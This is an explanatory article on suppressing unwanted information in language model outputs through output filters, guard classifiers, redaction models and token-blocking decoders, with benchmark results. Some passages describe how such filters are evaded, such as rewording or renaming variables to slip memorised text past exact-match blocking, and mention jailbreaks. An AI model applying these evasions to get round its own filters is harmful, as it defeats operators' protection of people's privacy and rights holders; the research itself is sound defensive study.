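# Output Filtering and Multi-Agent Sanitisation of Language Model Responses

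## What removing information from a language model can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one short fragment, or token, at a time. It relies on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the program predicts a very large body of text well. The weights store facts from that text in a form that nobody can read directly, and some of these facts are ones that a person, a publisher or a government would rather the model did not repeat. Output filtering and multi-agent sanitisation both act on the text the model generates and leave the model itself unchanged. In output filtering, a separate component, the output filter, reads the generated text and passes, blocks or alters it. Multi-agent sanitisation is a more elaborate version in which several model calls with different instructions inspect an answer and rewrite it so that it stays useful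 without disclosing the unwanted information.

A woman finds that a chatbot can state her birthplace and employer, and she asks the company that runs it to make it stop. Such systems are often built to handle requests like hers. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) focuses on people like her, whom a single Wikipedia article mentions and whom a model trained on a crawl of the web can still describe correctly. It sets aside famous people, such as a former president of the United States, because they are already in the public eye and appear in so many documents that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean. The woman in this example is the target, the term for any person, work, fact or subject that the system must not disclose.

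### Where the operator can act

The company can delete the article about her from the training data and train a new model on the rest. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Ken Ziyu Liu (2024) points out that retraining is expensive and that finding everything to delete is a lot of work, such as every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. A developer who plans ahead can reduce the cost by splitting the training data into separate portions, training one model on each and combining their answers. Deleting an article then requires retraining only the model that saw it. However, large models get much of their strength from scale, which is a reason not to split them. A company could also collect deletion requests and fulfil them all at its next scheduled retraining.

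Changing the weights of the existing model costs less. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. The bluntest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the documents about the woman, so that the model assigns them a lower probability. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler method that swaps names. The developer takes an unfinished sentence such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", replaces Wattenbach's name with another person's, records what the model predicts next, and trains the model to make that same prediction for the original sentence.

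Early results with fine-tuning were poor. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on two small models. When the material to be removed made up 1% of the data, a statistical test could distinguish every altered model from one never trained on that material. With larger amounts, the models that passed the test had become unusable.

An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and add an instruction to the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as though they had never known of the Harry Potter books. This halved a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score for familiarity with the books, but the same approach had no effect on the answers of a model that had learned about fictional authors through fine-tuning. The operator can also forbid particular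 tokens or lower their probability while the model writes. Once the answer is complete, a filter can check it, or a chain of model calls can rewrite it, before anything reaches the user. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class such agent-based pipelines among the methods that suppress information and do not try to remove it.

### Removal: the comparison with a retrained model

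Removal has a precise definition, which compares the altered model with the one that the developer would have got by leaving the data out from the start. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as follows. Let D be the training data, F the part of D whose influence has to go (the forget set), and R everything else in D (the retain set). Write Θ_R for a model trained from scratch on R, and Θ′ for the model that comes out of the deletion procedure. The procedure achieves exact removal if, for every D and every F,

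𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R)

The symbol 𝓛 stands for a probability distribution over models. The definition needs a distribution because training is random. Two runs on the same data typically start from different random numbers, process the documents in a different order and end with different weights. Comparing one altered model with one retrained model would therefore prove little. Removal is exact when the deletion procedure and retraining produce the same distribution over models.

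For large models this is rarely attainable, so most work settles for a tolerance:

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Dist is any agreed measure of distance between the distributions, and τ is the largest distance that still counts as success. One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set S of possible outcomes, the probability that Θ′ falls in S may be at most e^ε times the probability that Θ_R does, plus δ, and the same must hold with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome could be at most about 10.5% more likely under one distribution than under the other.

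In the case of the woman and the chatbot, the forget set is the article about her, plus whatever copies of it the company can find. If a newspaper archive in the retain set also gives her birthplace, a retrained model can still state it, and Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly altered model should be able to do the same. If no other document gives it, a retrained model may well make one up. There is no particular reason to expect a retrained model to decline politely whenever her name comes up, so a system that always does so fails the test for removal, even though it satisfies her request.

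Researchers differ somewhat on what has to match a retrained model. Ren and colleagues define the goal by outputs alone. The distribution of answers should come as close as possible to the retrained model's, and they explicitly include methods that change only the prompt. Yoon and colleagues also let developers measure the distance on behaviour, but they don't count filters as removal because the weights stay the same. In principle, a filter that reproduced a retrained model's answers, including its mistakes, could meet the output-based definition. But operators who install filters usually want no output about the target, which is a different goal from matching a retrained model. Thaker and colleagues concede that their own filters would fail a statistical comparison with a retrained model, but they argue that a user who reaches the system only through its interface never has the retrained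 model to compare it with.

### Suppression, and why one word covers both

Suppression means preventing disclosure of learned information that may remain in the model. The evidence for it comes from the answers that reach the user. A leak is an answer that discloses the target information, and a false block occurs when the system withholds or alters an answer that did not disclose it. An operator can usually reduce leaks by accepting more false blocks.

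Researchers call both removal and suppression "unlearning". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces how the word came to cover both. Since around 2016, researchers and policymakers have looked to unlearning as a way to comply with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have personal data erased. Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of labels such as "dog" or "cat". Deleting a training example might change the label an input received, but not the set of possible labels. A generative model can output nearly anything, including a paragraph about the person who asked for deletion, so researchers widened the goal to cover outputs and kept the word. Yoon and colleagues argue that the term is now overused and should go back to meaning only removal.

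Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the other. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and retrain, and the new model could still draw something very like him, because models generalise beyond the exact items in their training data. Bogen and colleagues use this example to argue that deletion works on discrete items in a data set, and the idea of Spider-Man is not such an item. Conversely, a filter may catch every mention of the woman's birthplace while the weights still hold it.

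### Personal data, copyright and hazardous knowledge

Personal data is the oldest reason for wanting information out of a model, and the forget set can at least be defined in principle as the documents that name the person. Ken Ziyu Liu describes such cases as access revocation, in which the owner wants back data that was on loan, possibly without permission. He includes copyrighted text in the same category. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. A publisher may object to the training itself, to outputs that come too close to the original, or to both. A filter can only address the outputs, which may or may not be legally sufficient.

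Liu treats the removal of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, as model correction, where removal is more a wish than a legal obligation and a good test result may be enough without a formal guarantee. The forget set is also much harder to specify. For example, an operator who wants to prevent help with bomb-making must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or the surrounding chemistry as well. Yoon and colleagues use this case to show that the boundary is a policy decision that inspecting the training data cannot settle.

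Much of this knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is useful to defenders as well as attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) therefore suggests giving everyday users a restricted model and approved users, such as virology researchers, the unrestricted one. A filter would make this easy to implement, since the operator could switch it off for individual accounts.

### What a person can reach, and what they try

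How well suppression works depends on what a person can access. Most users see only the answers to questions they send through a website or a programming interface (API). Someone with access to the system's internal steps can also read the hidden prompt, the draft that a filter blocked, and the notes passed from one model call to the next. In a multi-agent pipeline, the first draft may well name the target, so an employee with the logs can read what the system withheld from the user. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

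Thaker and colleagues' case for filters assumes that people can see only the model's answers. They argue that once a developer has published the weights, deleting information later cannot recall the copies already released. Removing personal data therefore makes sense only if the weights have stayed private, in which case outsiders have access only to the answers. This is a fair point about outsiders, but it does not cover the company's own staff, a thief who copies the weights, or a later decision to release them.

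They also assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks ordinary questions, some of them about the target, but does not try to defeat the system with specially engineered prompts (jailbreaks) or by planning each query around earlier answers. A neighbour who looks the woman up out of idle interest fits the description. The assumption is mild, but read strictly it excludes some innocent behaviour, since anyone who asks a follow-up question is adapting to an earlier answer.

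### The test sets and a measure of overlap

TOFU, one of four test sets that recur in this research, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs on 200 fictional authors. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent the authors so that they would not appear in any existing model's training data. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all the pairs, tries to remove the information about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compares the result with a model that was not trained on those authors.

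WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), by Liu and colleagues, contains 476 questions about 100 real but little-known people that a model should no longer answer correctly. Another 1,826 questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. For example, a model that loses the career of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach should still place his birthplace, Rantzau, in Holstein. A further 493 questions are about unrelated famous people.

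WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), by Li and colleagues, is a set of several thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to test knowledge closely related to dangerous information without revealing that information. Removal is considered more successful the closer a model's accuracy falls to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Unlearning researchers use it to check whether a method damages knowledge it was not meant to remove. A good method should leave the score unchanged.

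These sets are old for the field but still in use. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on refusal rules, uses TOFU, WMDP and MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on a method that alters the weights, uses WMDP and MMLU.

Free-text answers need a different measure, and a common one is ROUGE-L. It belongs to ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of measures that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. The recall form used with TOFU takes the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. In an example from Lin (2004), the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" scores 0.5, even though it reverses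 who killed whom.

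## Checking a finished answer before it is sent

The simplest output filter works on complete answers. The model writes its whole answer, and the operator's system holds it back while the filter checks it. If the filter finds nothing about a target, the user gets the answer unchanged. Otherwise the user gets a fixed one-sentence refusal that the operator wrote in advance. The user has to wait for the model and then for the filter, so some operators prefer filters that act while the model is still writing.

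A fixed refusal does little to help the user, but it contains no false statements. Thaker and colleagues noticed that models fine-tuned to forget a topic were more likely to make up an answer about it, whereas prompts and filters more reliably produced a refusal.

### Keywords, classifiers and a second model

The most basic filter, keyword matching, searches the answer for names on the operator's list and blocks it if it finds one. This takes very little computation, and it is easy to see why an answer was blocked. But the filter can miss people who are referred to in other ways. If someone asks where the woman from the earlier example was born, and the model replies "She was born in Lyon," the answer passes because her name appears only in the question. Searching the question as well solves this case, but it does not catch a nickname, a misspelling or a description such as "the deputy head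 of the school on Mill Road". Keyword matching also wrongly blocks answers about other people with the same name.

A trained classifier scores how likely a text is to concern a target. The operator blocks every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also wrongly blocks more answers. A developer can build a classifier with little compute by keeping an existing language model's weights fixed and training only a small extra layer, the classification head, which turns the model's internal numbers into a yes or a no. The developer needs labelled examples and may have to retrain the head whenever a new person asks to be left out.

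An operator can also ask a second language model whether the answer contains information about anyone on a list of targets. This needs no training, and adding a target only means adding a name. But it requires a full model call for every answer, including the great majority that have nothing to do with any target.

### The TOFU filtering experiment

In 2024 Thaker and colleagues compared these filters on TOFU, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had memorised most of the answers word for word during fine-tuning. The system was supposed to refuse all 20 questions about each of 2, 10 or 20 target authors, for a total of 40, 200 or 400 questions.

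For the language-model filter, they used a single prompt to ask whether the text contained information about any of the listed people, with yes or no as the only allowed answers. They gave this prompt to GPT-4 and, separately, to a Llama-2-7B model that had never seen the TOFU data. They also trained a classification head on Llama-2-7B for each of the three target lists and wrote a keyword filter that looked for the listed people's names. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of target questions that the system refused, and the second is the percentage of other questions that it answered correctly.

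| Filter | 2 target authors | 10 target authors | 20 target authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, no extra training | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with trained head | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Keyword matching | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

GPT-4 blocked between 92% and 98% of the target questions, and the system still answered more than 99% of the others correctly. This result is slightly less impressive because GPT-4 had created the fictional authors, and Thaker and colleagues call its success as a filter perhaps unsurprising.

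Llama-2-7B without extra training was a poor filter. With ten names on the list, it flagged nearly every answer, so it blocked 99.5% of the target questions, the highest figure for that list, but only 9.9% of the other questions got a correct answer. Thaker and colleagues leave open whether the length of the list or the particular names caused this. Length alone probably does not explain it, since the share of other questions answered correctly rose to 21.2% when the list grew to twenty names.

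Training a classification head on the same model repaired most of the damage. With ten target authors, the system refused 99% of the questions it should have refused and answered 99% of the rest. The training fits on a single workstation graphics card. But Thaker and colleagues both trained and tested these heads on TOFU data, and a head can fail badly on text that differs from its training examples. A head they trained on scraped articles did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects.

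Keyword matching did about as well as the more elaborate filters. It never blocked a question about another author, and it caught every target question on the shortest list, which had two targets. On the longer lists it missed 6% and 8% of target questions, and the trained head caught more. Keyword matching worked well because nearly every question in TOFU names exactly one author, whereas people in ordinary conversation stop using a name once it is clear whom they mean.

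### When almost nobody asks about a target

Between 1% and 10% of the questions in these tests concerned a target. The share would be far lower for a public chatbot with a short list of private individuals, so wrong refusals could outnumber correct ones. With two target authors, GPT-4 caught 95% of target questions and mishandled at most 0.2% of the others. If one question in 1,000 were about a target, a filter with those rates would correctly block about 9.5 of the 10 target questions in every 10,000, and wrongly block up to 20 of the other 9,990. About two thirds of refusals could then go to people who asked about something else.

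The 0.2% is an upper bound on false blocks. Thaker and colleagues counted how many of the other questions got a correct answer, so the shortfall also includes any question that the filter let through but the model got wrong. The 95% is also uncertain because it rests on 40 questions, of which the filter missed two. A standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 83% to 99%.

The general formula is short. Let π be the share of questions that concern a target, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of other questions that it wrongly blocks. The share of all blocks that are correct is

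precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.001, r = 0.95 and f = 0.002, precision is 0.32. Researchers call r the recall, and they often combine it with precision into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.48 here. If half of the questions concerned a target, a filter with the same r and f would have a precision of 0.998 and an F1 of 0.97. An F1 score from a test set is therefore a poor guide to how many refusals will be mistaken, unless questions about targets are about as common in the test set as in real use.

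### Classifiers with fixed categories

Developers have released models built specifically for filtering since Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 came out. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight classifiers from Alibaba, which anyone can download and run, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. One version reads finished text, and another reads answers token by token. The developers trained the first on more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers in many languages. It receives the conversation together with the answer, which helps with replies like "She was born in Lyon", and sorts the answer into one of several categories of harm. The relevant categories here are unauthorised disclosure of personal information and copyright violation.

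The model labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial. To identify controversial texts, the developers trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was stricter. They labelled a text controversial when the two models disagreed. An operator can run the filter in a strict mode that blocks controversial answers or a loose mode that lets them through.

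The largest model has an average F1 of 83.9% on seven English test sets of finished answers. The developers got this figure by picking whichever mode did better on each test set, which an operator cannot do in advance. The strict mode alone averages 83.6%, so the choice made little difference. The smallest model, with less than a tenth of the weights, reaches 82.0%. The developers report that the model is worse at recognising the copyright category than most others, and they attribute this to the category's rarity.

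These scores cover harmful content in general, including violence, fraud and privacy violations. They do not measure whether the filter can suppress information about a particular person. A fixed category for personal information does not list which people or details to withhold, so the filter might stop an answer that gives out a stranger's medical records but let through one that names the woman's employer, which she has asked the company not to disclose.

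### Filters that read a written policy

An operator with unusual requirements can use a model that takes the rules as part of its input. OpenAI released two such open-weight models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The operator writes a policy in ordinary prose, for example that no answer may give the birthplace or employer of anyone on an attached list, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the text can be a user's message, a model's answer or a whole conversation, and developers can change the policy whenever they need to. This is much like Thaker and colleagues' yes-or-no instruction to GPT-4, except that the model is trained for the task and the rules can be more detailed.

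OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, on an internal test. The test is hard because the model received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's much larger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2%, and an unreleased internal filter scored 52.2%. On two ordinary moderation test sets, with one overall judgement per text, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. *PAM* (2025), a paper from outside OpenAI, found a similar average F1 score of 81% for the smaller model, with scores between 69% and 93% on individual test sets.

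In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models follow a policy with many rules. They created 1,000 conversations and paired each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 separate rules, of which the conversation breaks five or six. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrites everything in terms of an invented framework that no model could have seen in training. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases on the easiest level, 35.3% on the next and 12.9% on the hardest. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases.

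Exact-match scores understate how well the models would handle a simple target list. If errors on different rules are independent, getting all 16 right 54% of the time means getting each one right about 96% of the time. But a 4% error rate is still 20 times the 0.2% in the example above, and would turn 20 false blocks into 400. Ordinary traffic should be easier, because many of SafePyramid's rules are designed to resemble the topic of the conversation without applying to it, while most questions to a chatbot are unrelated to any target.

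Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a word or phrase in the conversation without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a claim the chatbot had attributed to someone else for the chatbot's own. A language model can therefore make some of the same errors as a keyword filter. When a rule had exceptions, the models usually erred by applying one too readily because a phrase seemed related to it. A privacy policy would need exceptions. The woman might not mind if the chatbot discusses a paper she published, so a rule about her employer would have to allow for the affiliation printed under the paper's title.

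Asking about one rule at a time helps the smaller models a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy, and then combined the verdicts, its exact-match score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. For an operator with a list of 500 people, this could mean 500 model calls per answer, although a lightweight search for plausible matches would reduce the number. GPT-5.5 also refused to give a verdict in 7.9% of cases, and the scores exclude those cases. An operator has to decide in advance whether to block an answer when the filter returns no verdict, which adds false blocks, or to send it and risk a leak.

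OpenAI concedes two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, so someone with a stable list of targets and enough data may prefer to train one. The model's reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI says it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content needs a full check, and sometimes runs the check in the background so that users do not have to wait. Part or all of an answer may then reach the user before the check finishes. That may be tolerable for abusive language, but a person's address cannot be taken back once someone has read it. Even with these savings, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

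### Masking personal details

A filter can replace a phone number with a placeholder and send the rest of the answer instead of withholding all of it. Many companies already use software that does this to customer records, and some of it would also work on model output. OpenAI released an open-weight model for this purpose, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). It labels all the tokens of a text in a single pass, which is much faster than writing out a verdict, and then joins the labels into continuous stretches of text to mask. It recognises eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

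OpenAI's announcement shows the model applied to a short business email. The model masks the names, email address and phone number, but also a product's launch date and a project file number, neither of which is obviously personal. The example probably shows more about false blocks than OpenAI intended.

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts (PII stands for personally identifiable information). After the company corrected mistakes in the test set's labels, precision rose to 96.8% and recall hardly changed. OpenAI (2026) explains in the model card that reviewers found these mistakes by looking at examples that Privacy Filter had apparently got wrong. Checking those examples is a sensible way to find bad labels, but it tends to raise the score because the reviewers had less reason to examine examples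 where the model and a bad label agreed.

The model scored lower in independent tests. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 data sets without any further training. On synthetic medical text it found 82% of the personal details, but only 32% of what it marked was correct. On English financial documents it found 49% of the personal details, and 64% of what it marked was correct. It recognised formatted account numbers in those documents but missed details in running text, such as the names of employers, which the woman wants kept out of answers. Email addresses and phone numbers were easiest to find, and personal names and postal addresses were hardest. On a test of names in general text, the model had an F1 of 0.21 for languages in the Latin alphabet and below 0.04 for Persian and Ukrainian.

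Some of the apparent errors come from strict scoring. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the model marked exactly the right characters, so masking a surname without the first name scored as a failure. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report that Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.17 on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages when only exact matches counted, and 0.51 when any overlap of the right type counted. Neither score is quite right for judging suppression, because half a name may or may not be enough to identify someone.

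Vats and colleagues compared Privacy Filter with four other detectors. The most sensitive details included health, religion, criminal records and dates of birth. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft that combines search patterns with a small model that recognises names, found only 7% of these details and 2% of partial mentions such as "J. Smith". Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, found 77% of the most sensitive details and 84% of the partial mentions. Privacy Filter found 57% of the most sensitive details, largely because its broad label for account numbers happened to cover many of them, but it had difficulty with categories like religion.

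Privacy Filter's performance also varies by document type. In *RedactionBench* (2026), its average score was 0.78 on academic documents, 0.64 on emails and 0.23 on computer logs. Extra training can close much of the gap in a particular setting. Uppala found that an older multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of synthetic English text, or about 1,000 of medical text. OpenAI says that a small amount of further training raised its model's F1 from 54% to 96% on one specialised task.

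The acceptable number of false blocks depends on who reads the result. *ASIRF* (2026), which tests a redaction system of language-model agents, treats a missed detail as a severe failure and an unnecessary redaction as a mild one. This makes sense for a company cleaning an archive before passing it on, but less sense for a chatbot, where an unnecessary redaction may remove what the user asked for, such as the date of a treaty. *RedacBench* (2026) argues that current techniques often remove too much harmless text and also miss passages whose meaning reveals a secret although they contain no name or number. A filter could easily miss the woman's birthplace in this way, because "She was born in Lyon" contains no email address, account number or date, and Privacy Filter has no category for birthplaces.

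### Sending answers to an outside filter

In tests by Uppala and by Vats and colleagues, general language models from OpenAI and Anthropic often found personal details that smaller tools missed. These models normally run on another company's servers, so using one as a filter means sending that company the text to check. Thaker and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records. If the hospital uses GPT-4 to check each answer for patient information, it sends OpenAI any such information the answer contains, even when the filter works perfectly and the user sees only a refusal.

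Sending the list of targets to the outside company is a second disclosure, and perhaps a worse one. The instruction in the TOFU experiment names every person the filter should protect. In the example with 10,000 questions, the operator would send that list 10,000 times, although only 10 of the questions concern anyone on it. The name of the woman who asked for less exposure would go out with every answer the chatbot gives, marked as someone who wanted to be left out. The outside company would also receive thousands of answers to people unconnected to her request.

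Operators can avoid sending answers to an outside service by running the filter on their own machines. Thaker and colleagues recommend their classification head partly for this reason. Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Privacy Filter can be downloaded, so an operator no longer has to choose between an outside service and a model as weak as Llama-2-7B. As a compromise, an operator can screen answers locally and send only doubtful ones to a stronger outside model. This sends fewer answers outside, but they are the ones most likely to concern a target.

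Masking names before the text is sent out does not help much. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four ways of removing personal details from a prompt before a language model receives it, on the grounds that every prompt containing such details spreads them further. Removing them works for tasks like extracting the skills from a CV, where the model doesn't need to know whose CV it is, but a filter with a target list has to match the text against particular people. The operator could replace each listed name with a code and send the code instead, but that requires software that can reliably find every mention of a listed person in an answer, which is most of what the filter itself has to do.

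## Stopping text while it is being generated

A chatbot usually displays its answer as the model writes it. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, but the user can start reading almost at once. A filter that checks only finished answers would delay the first word by those ten seconds plus the time the check takes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, lists a short wait for the first word among the requirements for a practical safeguard. To keep that wait short, operators have to check the text during generation. Some of these checks compare the wording with a list of protected passages, and others judge what the text means.

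### Blocking listed passages one token at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, added a check to this step and called the result MemFree decoding. Before accepting a token, the decoder checks whether that token and the nine before it appear together in a table of sequences from the training data. If they do, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely one.

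Suppose a protected article contains the words "the river had already taken two bridges when the mayor", where each word is one token. A model that has memorised the article can write the first nine words freely. The tenth, "mayor", would complete a listed sequence, so the decoder might write "council" instead.

A cruder method would let the model finish, compare the answer with the training data and start again after a match. Ippolito and colleagues rejected this because a model that assigns very high probability to a memorised passage produces it again on nearly every attempt, so the user gets no answer.

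The lookup has to be fast and the table far smaller than the training data, and a Bloom filter meets both requirements. It starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. To add a sequence, the program passes it through k hash functions, each of which turns text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it computes the k positions the same way and checks their bits. If any bit is 0, the sequence is certainly not on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the sequence is probably on the list, but other sequences may have set them. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a listed sequence but sometimes matches an unlisted one.

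The rate of false matches follows from a short calculation. Adding n sequences means setting a bit kn times. Each time, a particular bit escapes with probability 1 − 1/m, so at the end it still holds a 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). An unlisted sequence produces a false match only if all k of its positions hold a 1:

false-match rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per sequence and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and the false-positive rate is about 0.8%. Doubling both the bits per sequence and the number of hash functions squares the rate, lowering it to about one in 15,000.

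The false-match rate of 0.8% applies to each lookup, and a 300-token answer needs at least 300 lookups, so it would contain about 2.5 false matches on average. These do little damage with MemFree decoding, because each one only replaces a token with the next most likely one. A filter that used the same table but refused the whole answer at the first match would refuse more than nine in ten harmless answers.

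Ippolito and colleagues built their table from the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text used to train several open models. They kept only the ten-token sequences that occur at least ten times, since models mostly memorise repeated text. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for a table of all the sequences. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core. Without the check, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo exactly reproduced more than 12,000 test passages from its training data. With the check, it reproduced four, all too rare in the Pile to be in the table.

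Entries in a standard Bloom filter share bits, so an operator cannot delete one without damaging others. If a publisher signs a licence and no longer wants its articles blocked, the operator has to rebuild the filter.

### Near-copies and ordinary phrases

MemFree decoding stops the model from completing any listed ten-token sequence, but the model can still copy an article by changing one token in ten. After "council" replaces "mayor", the most recent ten tokens no longer match any listed sequence, so the model can continue with the article's own words until it is about to complete another.

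Ippolito and colleagues measured the remaining memorised text with BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1 based on the short word sequences two texts share. They treated any score above 0.75 as copying. MemFree lowered the scores, but they stayed around 0.6 for models of every size. Some of the remaining text differed from the original only by a misspelt word, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". Even without any filter, counting near-copies as well as exact copies found up to twice as many memorised passages as counting exact copies alone.

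The same thing happened with GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, which had an option to suppress suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues found that, with the option on, Copilot still suggested public code with the capitals or spacing changed. If a programmer gave variables French names, Copilot could return a well-known routine with French names throughout, which the filter did not catch. These experiments date from 2022, and the models are weak by current standards, but better models are also better at rewording. Ippolito and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models improved, because nobody can list every way of restating a passage.

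The table also blocks text that nobody wants to protect. The official names of American laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, can fill ten tokens. Among reference summaries of bills in the United States Congress, 89% contained at least one blocked sequence, although only 3% of their sequences were in the table. In one Russian test set, 43% of sequences were blocked. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and breaks Russian words into many small pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a word or two.

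This kind of blocking does almost nothing for the woman who wants her birthplace kept out of answers. "She was born in Lyon" is shorter than ten tokens, and a model can state the same fact in many other ways. Exact matching is better suited to copyright, where the exact wording matters.

### Rewriting long quotations, with a guarantee

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that uses a Bloom filter to find quotations from protected works and a language model to remove them. The filter stores every 25-character stretch of the protected works. After a model finishes a draft, BloomScrub looks up every 25-character stretch of the draft and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If the longest quotation reaches a limit that the operator has set, a second model receives the draft with a list of the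 quotations to reword. BloomScrub checks the new version and repeats the process up to a maximum number of rounds. If a long quotation still remains, the system can send a refusal instead.

A Bloom filter never misses a listed item, so the system finds every exact quotation of at least 25 characters from the works in the table. Switching on refusal therefore guarantees that no answer contains an exact quotation longer than the limit from those works. False matches hardly matter, because the system needs 26 overlapping matches in a row to detect a 50-character quotation, and a table with a low error rate will almost never produce that many by chance.

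To test the system, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 28,000 New York Times articles, then gave it the opening of each article to continue. They repeated the test with 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Without protection, about 20% of the continuations contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. After rewriting with a 50-character limit, almost none contained a quotation that long, but 10.9% of the New York Times continuations and 5.6% of the CNN and Daily Mail continuations still contained one of more than 50 characters. Refusing instead of rewriting reduced both percentages to zero.

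To keep the guarantee, the system therefore withheld roughly one answer in nine on the New York Times articles. It would withhold far fewer from ordinary users, since the experimenters had trained the model on the protected articles and then prompted it to continue them. Some of the refusals would also be hard to justify, because many of the quotations that survived rewriting contained long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" (62 characters). With a 50-character limit and that name in the table, the system could not mention the church by its full name.

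Rewriting text with BloomScrub harmed the content less than blocking tokens with MemFree decoding. On questions about facts in the New York Times articles, the unprotected model scored 47.9% on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 47.8% for BloomScrub and 45.0% for MemFree. BloomScrub also copied less. The longest match between any continuation and the original text was 542 characters without protection, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub.

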